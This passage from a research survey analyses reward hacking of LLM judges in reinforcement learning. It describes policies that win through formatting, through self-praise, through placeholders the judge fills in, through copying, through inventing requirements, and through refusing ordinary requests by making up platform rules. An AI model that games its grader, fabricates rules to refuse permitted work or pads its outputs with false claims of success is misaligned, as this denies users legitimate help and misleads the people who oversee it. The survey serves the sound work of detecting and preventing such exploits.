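To isolate the effect of layout, Su had GPT-4o rewrite answers from several models with headings and bullet points, without changing their content, and then grade them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the rewriting. On HotpotQA, the other models gained 7 to 15 points, but the hacked policy lost 4 to 5. Su concludes that the hacked policy's scores depended on its particular format.

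The experiment isn't decisive, because both rewriters know many more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model and could have corrected answers while tidying them. The post doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference. The hacked policy also gained 10 points on SimpleQA when GPT-4o rewrote its answers, nearly as much as the untrained model. Even if layout explains the untrained model's entire 12-point gain, the hacked policy had gained 26 points, so something besides tidy formatting must have contributed, perhaps the invented background or the extra length.

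The three other models trained only on HotpotQA showed no similar collapse, and neither did Qwen3-4B when its training included other rewards. One possible reason for the second result is that headings add no reward on a mathematics problem that a program checks, but Su did not test this.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which had worked examples and many special rules, with a five-line prompt asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and lowered the judge's temperature from 0.5 to zero. The problem never recurred over many further runs. But it had appeared in only 1 of the 16 original runs, so if the new judge were no better, another 16 runs would still all be clean about 36% of the time. The post doesn't give the number of later runs, so the shorter prompt looks promising but hasn't been shown to fix the problem.

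Extra length can work in a similar way. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to write the next turn of a conversation, with the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. Their replies were implausibly long, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, and asked needless questions. Some also copied recent turns word for word. The researchers filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, but the policy developed new ones. The same replies worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that is because it is a much stronger model and how much is because the policy had never trained against it.

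### Persuasive framing

Some templates contain instructions to the judge on how to regard the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an elaborate one while comparing judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their *gold-standard judge*, the stand-in for true quality. It rated about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the ratings. Some of these smaller judges learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning. Each smaller judge then provided the reward for training policies with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps, on general instructions without reference answers. The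 gold-standard judge also scored the policies on 1,000 held-out instructions, so the researchers could compare its scores with the reward.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. The reward climbed towards the maximum of 9 while the gold-standard score fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges did well on both scores. Their gold-standard score rose slowly at first, then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

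The judges' agreement with the gold standard, measured on ordinary answers before policy training, did not predict these outcomes:

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold standard | Policy's gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as the reward rose |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as the reward rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Never became high |
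| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Became high |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Became high |

A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused ordinary requests, so these numbers make reasoning judges look like a better solution than they are. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the policy claimed that the platform's rules forbade the essay, invented a rule that matched the request, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected used this strategy.

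The policy got a high gold-standard score because it had found a template that both judges overrated, not because its answers were better. A second judge is a poor check on the first if one has trained the other, and here the small judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and may have picked up some of its weaknesses.

After seeing similar tricks in early experiments, Liu and colleagues had already added rules against them to the judge's prompt. They tried several more versions of the prompt aimed at this exact strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. A KL penalty didn't prevent hacking of the non-reasoning judges either.

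Because the invented rule changes with each request, a search for identical answers would miss this template, just as it would miss a stock frame with borrowed phrases. Instead of describing the council's footbridge report, the policy might output a statement that a rule forbids comment on council infrastructure. If the document were the school budget, the rule would concern public spending, and the answer would again fail to describe the document.

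#### Transfer to another benchmark

The refusal template also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

Another Llama-3.1-8B policy was trained with an 8B reasoning model as its judge, which chose the better of two answers instead of rating one. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request, choosing ones that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and penalised the other answer for missing them.

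This transfer is the most worrying result in the study, because the benchmark used a different judge, different instructions and, for the first policy, a different form of scoring. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did worse on the benchmark, so the result may also depend on what the starting model tends to write.

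#### Self-praise

The Llama policy's refusals included self-praise, which can also appear on its own. In the CHERRL experiments described earlier, researchers planted a preference for self-praise in the judge. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) found the same preference without planting it.

The policy simulates computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal would display after a given command. An LLM judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The policy began to insert remarks saying that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. A real terminal would show neither, so these additions made the simulation less faithful while raising its score.

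In response, the team combined the judge's scores with those of programs that check exact correctness, in a ratio of nine to one. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully predictable, so self-praise there earned no reward. Finally, they showed the judge only the text marked as the prediction, without the policy's reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls the resulting reward stable but gives no figures for how common self-praise was before or after these changes, or for how much each one contributed.

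When the judge is shown only part of a response, it also matters what the judge receives if that part is missing. In their experiments on mathematics problems, Lyu and colleagues passed on only the policy's boxed answer, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. The planted patterns had no box, so they reached the judge in full. Giving unboxed answers zero would have blocked these patterns, but it would also have failed correct answers in the wrong format.

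### Why these forms earn too much

The templates that judges score too highly all commonly accompany good work. Worked solutions begin with an announcement, careful explanations often have headings, and a refusal with a clear reason is the right response to a dangerous request. Form and substance usually appear together in ordinary answers, so a judge that relies partly on form still agrees well with people. Training a policy against that judge separates the two, because the policy can keep the rewarded form and drop the substance. This would explain why agreement with people on ordinary answers revealed so little about the judges of Zhao and colleagues or Liu and colleagues, though neither study tested the explanation directly.

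A judge may accept a template even when it has the information it needs to reject it. The judges that accepted empty openings and invented background could see the correct answer.

These cases don't show how common the problem is. Researchers are more likely to write up a run that fails badly than one that works, and Su's case was the only failure among 16 runs.

### Repeated form in good answers

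A policy can also repeat itself while answering well. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of many sizes to respond to users in situations where honesty meant revealing awkward information. In one situation, an activist asks an assistant how the protest plans are going, and the assistant knows that the activist's personal data has leaked. A trained reward model provided the reward, and GPT-4o assessed the trained policies' responses for deception and stylistic habits.

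The habits were mild in the Llama models, mostly stock closing questions and an often-repeated opening word. They were much stronger in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Nearly all its responses opened with "Unfortunately" and a statement that it had to inform the user of something. This policy had collapsed by any count of repeated openings, but many of its responses were truthful.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earns a high reward whatever the content. But the opening also suits the task, since the honest response often contains bad news. The repetition alone doesn't show which explanation is right. That would require comparing the rewards for truthful and deceptive responses that share this opening, and for the same truthful content with and without it.

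Suppose every description in the footbridge task begins "This report concerns". The repeated words do little harm if the rest of the sentence names the bridge and the flood. A developer could remove the phrase and check whether the judge's score changes, then restore it and replace the bridge with the school budget. A large drop in score without the phrase would show that the judge is rewarding it. If changing the subject makes no difference, the judge isn't checking the description against the report. Penalising the phrase would reveal neither problem, and it would lower the scores of accurate descriptions as well as empty ones.

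## How the judge's view of the source changes what it rewards

A judge can check a description against the council's report only if its prompt contains the report or something derived from it. Write the reward as

reward = r(y, v(x))

where x is the document, y is the policy's answer and v(x) is the judge's view of the document. If two documents produce the same view, any given answer earns the same reward for both, apart from randomness in the scoring.

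When the judge is shown none of the source, v(x) is the same for every document and the reward reduces to r(y). The same sentence then scores highest for both the footbridge report and the school budget, so the policy maximises its reward by writing that sentence every time. A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In the earlier formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp(r/β) no longer depends on the document, so any remaining link between answer and document comes from the starting model. Mode collapse is then a correct solution to the training problem, and better optimisation brings the policy closer to it.

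*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a general condition for a sufficient view. Two sources may look the same to the judge only if every possible answer deserves the same verdict for both. A view that shows only the words "council report" fails, because a report on parking charges would look identical to the one on the footbridge.

The table applies this reasoning to four possible answers in the running example.

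| Answer to the footbridge report | Judge sees nothing | Judge sees a reference sentence | Judge sees the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague praise | Looks acceptable | Lacks the reference's content | Lacks the report's content |
| A precise sentence about the school budget | Looks excellent | Contradicts the reference | Contradicts the report |
| A true sentence about the repair cost, which the reference omits | Looks excellent | May look wrong | Can be confirmed |
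| The report's opening line, copied | Looks acceptable | May look close to the reference | Recognisable as a copy, but perfectly faithful |

These are the distinctions a judge could draw. In training runs, judges have often failed to draw them.

### No reference answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy on the verdicts of a judge that was shown the question and the answer but no reference. Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and judged them. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. A restrictive answer format discouraged step-by-step reasoning, which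 kept accuracy low.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct one, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The judge's reward, not DPO, therefore caused the gap to widen.

That gap can be written exactly:

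acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers, which produced a gap of 51 points. Training raised the share of wrong answers accepted to about 91% and the gap to 74 points, so more than two thirds of the final gap existed before training.

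The formula also implies that the gap cannot exceed the policy's error rate, since a policy that is usually right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy started at about 84% and the gap after training was 9 points. The 74-point gap comes from a setting designed to expose the problem, although any policy working on tasks too hard for it is in a similar position.

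After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic. They also misled judges not used in training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, and the larger Qwen3-14B went from 57% to 77%. Zhou then rewarded an answer only if all three judges on a panel, each from a different model family, accepted it. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy seems to have learned errors that look right to language models in general.

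The gap between a judge's verdicts and the results of real tests can grow without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 solutions to each programming problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. Compared with writing only one solution, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked stayed between 27% and 29%.

With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, only three of five runs showed the inflation, so hacking was not inevitable. Mode collapse was also never complete. Arithmetic problems have different answers, so a policy that gave the same answer to all of them could not have stayed at 20% accuracy.

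#### Making the judge answer first

The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems correctly when it couldn't see the policy's answer. Yet when told to recompute the answer before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

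In another set of runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earned the reward when its answer matched the judge's. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. This reward prevented hacking, but the policy's arithmetic accuracy stayed flat.

This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who suspect that judges accept empty answers because the judges solve the question themselves. Those judges may have ignored the policy's answer, whereas Zhou's rule requires that answer to match.

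In effect, the judge writes its own reference answer, which helps only if the judge can solve the task and a program can compare the results. On the programming problems, answering first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Descriptions are harder still, because a judge that has never seen the council's report can't write its own description of the footbridge, however the prompt orders the steps. Unlike Zhou's judge, which had the relevant information but failed to use it, this judge lacks the information it needs.

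### A target answer in view

While training a model to propose research ideas, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate as Reward* that a target answer made it harder for the judge to reject an answer with no content, although it should make this easier.

The policy, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received only a research question. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, also received the abstract of a published paper that answered the question. It gave a reward of 1 if the policy's idea matched the paper's method and 0 otherwise. Training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty.

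For about six epochs (passes through the training data), the average reward stayed near zero. It then rose sharply and settled near 1 by epoch 11. The policy had learned to submit an unfilled placeholder where the idea should have been, and its ideas had not improved. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea itself while reasoning in writing before its verdict. It then compared that idea with the abstract and approved the match.

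This template contained nothing about any question and worked on nearly all of them. Showing the judge the target abstract increased the template's reward, because any idea the judge derived from the abstract was bound to agree with it.

Two features of the set-up probably helped the policy find this template, although the researchers tested neither. The policy's prompt included a sample layout with slots to fill in, so the policy could produce an unfilled slot by copying the prompt. Genuine attempts also earned almost no reward, because a research question has many reasonable answers and only one paper's method counted. When a placeholder was rewarded, few other samples in its group therefore scored as well. Salimi and colleagues discovered the problem by reading samples that had earned the full reward.

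#### Three judges instead of one

The final system uses three copies of gpt-oss-120b. Two analysts break the abstract and the proposed idea into their methodological parts and discuss whether they match. An evaluator reads the discussion and decides the reward. The analysts are also instructed not to invent an idea if the proposal is only a placeholder. That instruction targets the exploit directly, so its removal can't be attributed to the debate alone.

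The researchers compared judge designs on 177 cases, each with a question, an abstract and a generated idea. Seven experts had labelled every case. Precision, the share of ideas accepted by the judge that the experts also accepted, was 0.85 for a single judge, 0.906 for a version with one analyst and 1.00 for the final system. But recall, the share of ideas accepted by the experts that the judge also accepted, fell from 0.49 for the single judge to 0.30 for the final system, and accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.78.

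The final judge's perfect precision rests on few acceptances. The reported recall and accuracy imply that the set held about 56 good ideas, of which the judge accepted about 17 in a typical run. If those 17 were a random sample, a judge that was wrong in up to 16% of its acceptances could still plausibly get all of them right. A judge can also reach perfect precision by accepting very few ideas. One rejected design had a precision of 1.00 with a recall of 0.033, which is about two accepted ideas.

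Salimi and colleagues also used the same 177 cases to compare more than 50 prompts and several arrangements of judges, so the winning design was partly fitted to those cases. The cases included examples of earlier reward hacking, so the result is reasonable evidence that the final judge resists exploits its designers already knew about. It can't rule out that a new policy will find others, because training can produce answers that nobody thought to collect.

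The finished policies provide better evidence about later training. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model, and scored slightly lower on feasibility. Each of its entries was selected from ten candidates, which probably raised its scores. But a policy still submitting placeholders could not have earned these ratings.

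### The full source in view

A judge that sees the whole source can recognise a false or empty description, but it may also treat overlap with the source as a sign of quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* that this happened at the jobs platform LinkedIn.

The policy, a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, reads a member's profile and writes a short job-search query. A good query reflects the member's qualifications, such as role and seniority, but omits employers, dates and other personal details that would narrow the search. The judge, Qwen3-8B, sees the full profile and scores the query from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from −1 to +1. An independent judge, Llama-3.3-70B, graded the results for 1,000 profiles with a stricter rubric. The researchers treated differences within 0.03 on this judge's scale as ties.

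Besides GRPO, they tried PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, and REINFORCE++ compares it with the average of the whole batch.

| Training run | Independent judge | Training judge | Queries in the lowest tier | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | +0.595 | +0.282 | 30.5% | 14.1 |
| GRPO, simpler rubric | −0.646 | −0.815 | 82.7% | 105.9 |
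| GRPO, full rubric | +0.559 | +0.374 | 28.4% | 17.1 |
| GRPO, full rubric and copying rule | +0.706 | +0.548 | 19.1% | 17.2 |
| RLOO, full rubric | +0.688 | +0.525 | 20.4% | 17.2 |
| REINFORCE++, full rubric | +0.702 | +0.524 | 20.1% | 16.7 |
| PPO, full rubric | +0.612 | +0.389 | 26.8% | 18.3 |

In the run with the simpler rubric, which had no penalty for copying, the policy learned to return long pieces of the profile. Its queries averaged 105.9 characters, about six times the average for the other trained policies. When the researchers regraded its queries with the full rubric, 82.7% fell into the lowest tier.

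The GRPO run with the full rubric failed less obviously. This rubric did penalise copying, and the training judge's average score rose by 0.092 over the starting model, while the independent judge's fell by 0.036. This divergence is typical of reward hacking, although the fall is only just larger than the threshold for a tie.

Liu and colleagues then added a rule against copying, which a simple program applies before the judge sees the query. If the query repeats a 6-gram from the profile (normally six words in a row) or a date range, it gets −1 and the judge never scores it. GRPO's score from the independent judge was 0.147 higher with this rule, the largest gain in the study apart from the one from replacing the simpler rubric.

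The training judge overstated the final policy's improvement, scoring its gain over the starting model at 0.265, or 2.4 times the independent judge's 0.111. Some of this difference may arise because the policy had less room to improve on the independent judge's scale, where the starting model already scored +0.595. If both scales end at +1, the policy covered 37% of the remaining distance on the training judge's scale and 27% on the independent judge's, so by this measure the inflation is only about 1.3-fold. The two judges also used different rubrics and came from different model families, and the researchers did not separate these effects.

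#### Did the rule work by preventing copying?

The researchers suggest that the judge sometimes overrated copied text and that GRPO amplified these mistakes, while RLOO and REINFORCE++ resisted them. The algebra partly supports this. With four rollouts per group, as here, RLOO's advantage is 4/3 of the difference between a rollout's reward and the group's average, so a small mistake by the judge stays small. GRPO divides that difference by the group's standard deviation, so a small mistake can produce a large advantage. If one copied query scores 0.1 and three honest ones score 0, the copy's advantage is +0.1 under RLOO and about +1.73 under GRPO. However, GRPO amplifies small correct differences just as much.

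The query lengths, however, make widespread long copying in the finished policy doubtful. Queries averaged 17.1 characters without the copying rule and 17.2 with it, while six copied words would usually take up 30 characters or more. If a tenth of the queries without the rule had been 40-character copies, the rest would have had to average less than 15 characters, which is shorter than the queries of any other trained policy.

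If the rule contributed to the gain, it must have applied at some point, perhaps to copying earlier in training or to short date ranges that hardly affected the average length. The gain may also be partly ordinary variation between training runs, because the study has one result for each configuration and its 0.03 threshold accounts only for the choice of test profiles. Liu and colleagues found no copying by the RLOO and REINFORCE++ policies but give no rate for GRPO without the rule. They tried the rule only with GRPO, so its effect on the other algorithms is unknown.

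The run with the simpler rubric is strong evidence that a judge that sees the full source can reward copying. The 0.147 gain is much weaker evidence that the rule helped by preventing copying.

### What a judge loses without the source

Hiding the source from the judge also causes problems, which Kumar and colleagues measured on seven public datasets. They gave judges the same prompt with and without the material that the answers had to respect.

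Showing a judge the source document changed its accuracy more than switching to a different judge did, at least among the three judges in one test. The test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest did better with the document than the most expensive did without it.

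In an example from another dataset, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts, since declining to guess is normally good behaviour. When the judge was given the passages, it noticed that one quoted a price range per square foot.

A judge without the source can also be too harsh. On a set of news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors when it couldn't see the article, and 31% when it could. Harshness can be a problem for training because GRPO learns from the differences between scores, and those differences have little to do with accuracy if the judge's objections have little to do with it.

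#### A reference is a poor substitute for the source

For the same news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge both the article and a correct reference summary written by a person. The share of correct sentences that the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%, and the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. They attribute this to the judge relying on the reference and flagging true statements that the reference omitted. In the footbridge example, the judge might reject a true sentence about the repair cost because the reference mentions only the flood.

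This finding comes from one dataset and one judge. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference helped, with balanced accuracy of 0.919 for the reference alone and 0.852 for the supporting text alone. A reference answer therefore suits a task with one right answer much better than a task with many good descriptions.

#### Revising on a judge's advice

Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their answers in response to a judge's written complaints. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. This fell to 70% after models revised their answers using complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, but rose to 88% when the judge had seen them. Models that were simply asked to revise, without any complaints, reached 87%.

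After revision based on advice from the judge that hadn't seen the instructions, responses failed 331 requirements they had previously met, compared with 56 after a simple request to revise. In a three-round version on a smaller set, the proportion of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. Because hiding the instructions entirely is an extreme test, the researchers also tried a judge that saw the user's general request but not the specific requirements. Its advice still lowered the proportion met by 8 points.

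Withholding material from the judge made revisions clearly worse than revising without advice only on IFEval, where the judge couldn't see the requirements themselves. On factual questions, advice from a judge without the supporting text lowered scores by about 4 points, but asking for a revision without advice lowered them by 3. On arithmetic problems, asking without advice lowered scores more than the uninformed judge's advice did.

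These experiments test judging and revision, and none uses reinforcement learning. The models revised individual answers in response to written comments, but they weren't trained on the judge's scores. The growing losses over three rounds resemble what repeated updates might do, but the models weren't searching for answers that the judge overrates. The results show how much a judge can detect with a given view of the source, but not how a policy would change if it were trained on thousands of the judge's scores.

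#### How much of the source is enough

Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, for 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages. The judge still found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88.

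The researchers chose the 11% after the answer was written, by looking for sentences close to its claims. The judge's view, v(x, y), therefore depended on the answer as well as the document. A keyword summary also gives the judge only part of the source's information, but it is normally fixed before the policy writes anything, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Vague praise also makes few specific claims, which leaves little to match against the source.

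### Showing the source only to the judge

A developer can prevent the policy from copying the source by not giving it the source. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues did this in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using about 100,000 questions generated from scientific and technical documents. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the judge, gpt-oss-20b, received the source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, with required elements and expected keywords.

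The researchers trained the policy with GRPO, using 32 rollouts per question and a light KL penalty (beta = 0.01). On held-out questions, the policy earned 71.7% of the available rubric points, up from 26.1% before training. A version trained only to imitate example answers earned 41.8%.

The same model judged both the training answers and these held-out answers, so the policy may have learned to score well with that particular judge. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out scores don't rule out hacking specific to this judge. A policy might, for example, earn points by filling its answers with technical terms that the rubrics are likely to list. The team had not measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges, and they reported a single training run with no estimate of how much the results vary between random seeds.

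Four benchmarks with answer keys provide a partial check for mode collapse. The trained policy improved on all of them, by 1 to 3 points on two mathematics tests and by 8 to 9 points on two versions of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It therefore can't have collapsed onto one answer for everything. The GPQA gains are harder to interpret because the untrained model scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Some of the improvement could come from answering in the expected form more often.

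Hiding the source from the policy works for these questions because a model can answer them from general knowledge. But the policy has to read the council's report to describe it in the footbridge sentence, so for descriptions the developer can restrict only what the judge sees.

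## Giving the judge a keyword summary instead of the source

One way to restrict what the judge is shown is to replace the source with a *keyword summary*, a short list of its key terms. For the council's report, the list might be "footbridge, flood, closure, repair cost, diversion". The policy still reads the whole report, but the judge scores the policy's sentence against only these five terms.

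Vague praise can seem to agree with a long report, but the hope is that it will have little in common with a short list of keywords. No published training run appears to compare a judge that sees the full source with one that sees only keywords. The case for keyword summaries therefore rests on reasoning about rewards and on related experiments, most of which had a different purpose.

### Making the list

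Before training, a separate model reads each document once and lists its key terms, perhaps five to ten. That range is a guess, since no experiment appears to have compared list lengths. During training, the policy receives the document but not the list, and the judge receives the policy's answer with the list instead of the document.

The separate model should write the keyword list before the policy answers. If it wrote the list afterwards, it might choose terms that suit the answer, and rollouts for the same document could be judged against different lists. GRPO would then treat differences between lists as differences between answers. Hiding the list from the policy also prevents the easiest exploit, which is reciting it.

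The list also has to differ between documents. "Council, residents, public money" fits the school budget about as well as the footbridge report, so a stock sentence about council spending could match both. A list of fifty terms would distinguish the documents but would again give a vague sentence many chances to match. The most useful terms are therefore the few that distinguish a document from the rest of the training set.

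Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, give indirect evidence of how much the choice of terms matters. They trained small models to write synthetic scientific abstracts and clinical notes that resemble private ones while limiting what anyone could learn about a single record. Each model worked from a compressed description of the text, which was either a topic defined by keywords, a summary of one or two sentences, or a table of attributes tailored to the dataset. The attribute tables produced the most realistic texts and the keyword topics produced the least realistic. One likely reason is that the topics came from a general model trained on public text, which can fit specialised documents badly. The evidence is indirect because each topic covered many documents and the descriptions guided a writer instead of a judge, but it suggests that the model extracting the keywords needs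 to know the field.

### Why a shorter view might help

A long source could favour a vague answer because it gives the judge more places to find apparent support. Suppose the policy describes the footbridge report as a clear and careful account of a matter of local importance. If the report has forty paragraphs, the judge might find support for that claim in the timetable, the table of costs or the note of thanks to residents. If each paragraph independently has a 5% chance of seeming to support the claim, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With five keywords and the same 5% chance for each, the figure is only 23%. The 5% chance is invented, and a real judge doesn't check paragraphs one at a time.

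The scores in the next table are also invented. They assume that a specific answer is right 80% of the time.

| Answer | Judge sees the full source | Judge sees keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Specific and right | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Specific and wrong | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Specific, on average | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The template scores 0.04 above the average specific answer when the judge sees the full source, but 0.29 below it when the judge sees a keyword summary instead. Almost all of this change comes from the template's score falling by half, since the specific answers' average hardly changes.

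GRPO's advantages show how this would affect training. Take a group of ten rollouts with five templates, four right answers and one wrong one:

| Answer | Advantage with the full source | Advantage with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Template | +0.16 | −0.86 |
| Specific and right | +0.54 | +1.22 |
| Specific and wrong | −2.95 | −0.57 |

Even when the judge is shown the full source, a right answer earns more than the template. The policy shifts toward the template because the single wrong answer's −2.95 outweighs the four right answers' combined +2.17. To break even with the template, the policy would have to answer correctly about 89% of the time. A policy that learned to be that accurate could move away from the template without any change to the judge.

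A constant answer can score better than a more informative one in other kinds of optimisation too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another, which rated code from 1 to 5. The system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. After one rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, the software could not read the ratings and filled in a 3 every time. The system adopted this version because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original mix of 4s and 5s, which lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92.

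#### Rewarding guesses

In the invented keyword scores, a specific but wrong answer earns 0.40 and the template earns 0.35, so even a policy that was always wrong would score higher by being specific. The difference between right and wrong answers also shrinks, from 0.45 to 0.30. Training against a keyword judge might therefore replace vague descriptions with confident false ones.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) saw a mild version of this trade-off in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's *activations*, the numbers that model computes internally while processing text. The researchers suspected that the standard training questions encouraged vagueness, partly because the activations often didn't contain the answers. They replaced those questions with ones about what the other model would write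 next in its reasoning.

The oracle's answers became more specific, and detected hallucinations initially rose. Bauer and colleagues think this happened because specific claims are easier to recognise as false. After further changes, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the full set of changes raised the score for avoiding vagueness from 0.076 to 0.205. Specificity and accuracy can therefore improve together, but these gains came from better training examples and other changes to the oracle, not from a judge's reward.

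### What real scores would have to do

For specific answers to win under a keyword judge, their average score has to exceed the template's:

p × R + (1 − p) × W > T

Here p is the share of specific answers that are right, R and W are the keyword judge's scores for right and wrong ones, and T is its score for the template. In the example, T has to be below 0.64. A judge that lowered the template's score from 0.70 to 0.65 would still favour it.

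A short view doesn't guarantee that T will fall far enough. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a method for describing features, which are patterns in a model's activations, in words. Its evaluation showed an LLM judge only the generated description and a short reference description for each feature. The judge had to accept synonyms, as well as any pair in which one concept included the other. Under that rule, "local infrastructure" would match "footbridge", and "a matter of local importance" might match too. The rule may be reasonable for evaluation, but using it as a reward would again favor vague answers. A keyword judge would need instructions to require the listed terms or equally specific equivalents.

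R also has to stay high, so the keyword list must emphasise the same things as good answers. A true sentence about the age of the footbridge could score badly if the list mentions only the closure and repair. The judge might also mark down everything outside the list. In a similar case, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge without any source caught every error only by calling every claim unsupported. If right answers scored as low as the template, the policy would gain nothing by being specific.

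A developer could measure R, W and T before training by collecting a right description, a wrong one and a stock sentence for each of a few hundred documents, then scoring them all with both views. This would show whether the order reverses, but only for known answers.

### The nearest training runs

Research on activation oracles comes closest to the footbridge problem, because an oracle also has to describe something and can get away with saying very little. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 samples of another model's reasoning. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. Answers were often too vague to be false, or were "kind of" correct without giving any specific insight. A keyword summary is meant to expose such answers.

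Bauer and colleagues also used DPO with an LLM judge to try to improve instruction following and reduce hallucination and vagueness, as they report in the forum post *Building better activation oracles*. Training was hard to stabilise and frequently ended in mode collapse. Even with a rubric, they struggled to get the judge to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

They then tried Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The rubric covered whether the answer was specific and falsifiable, added insight, was obviously wrong, and followed instructions. It also included a "swap test", which presumably checks whether the answer would fit a different input just as well. This training brought no significant gains.

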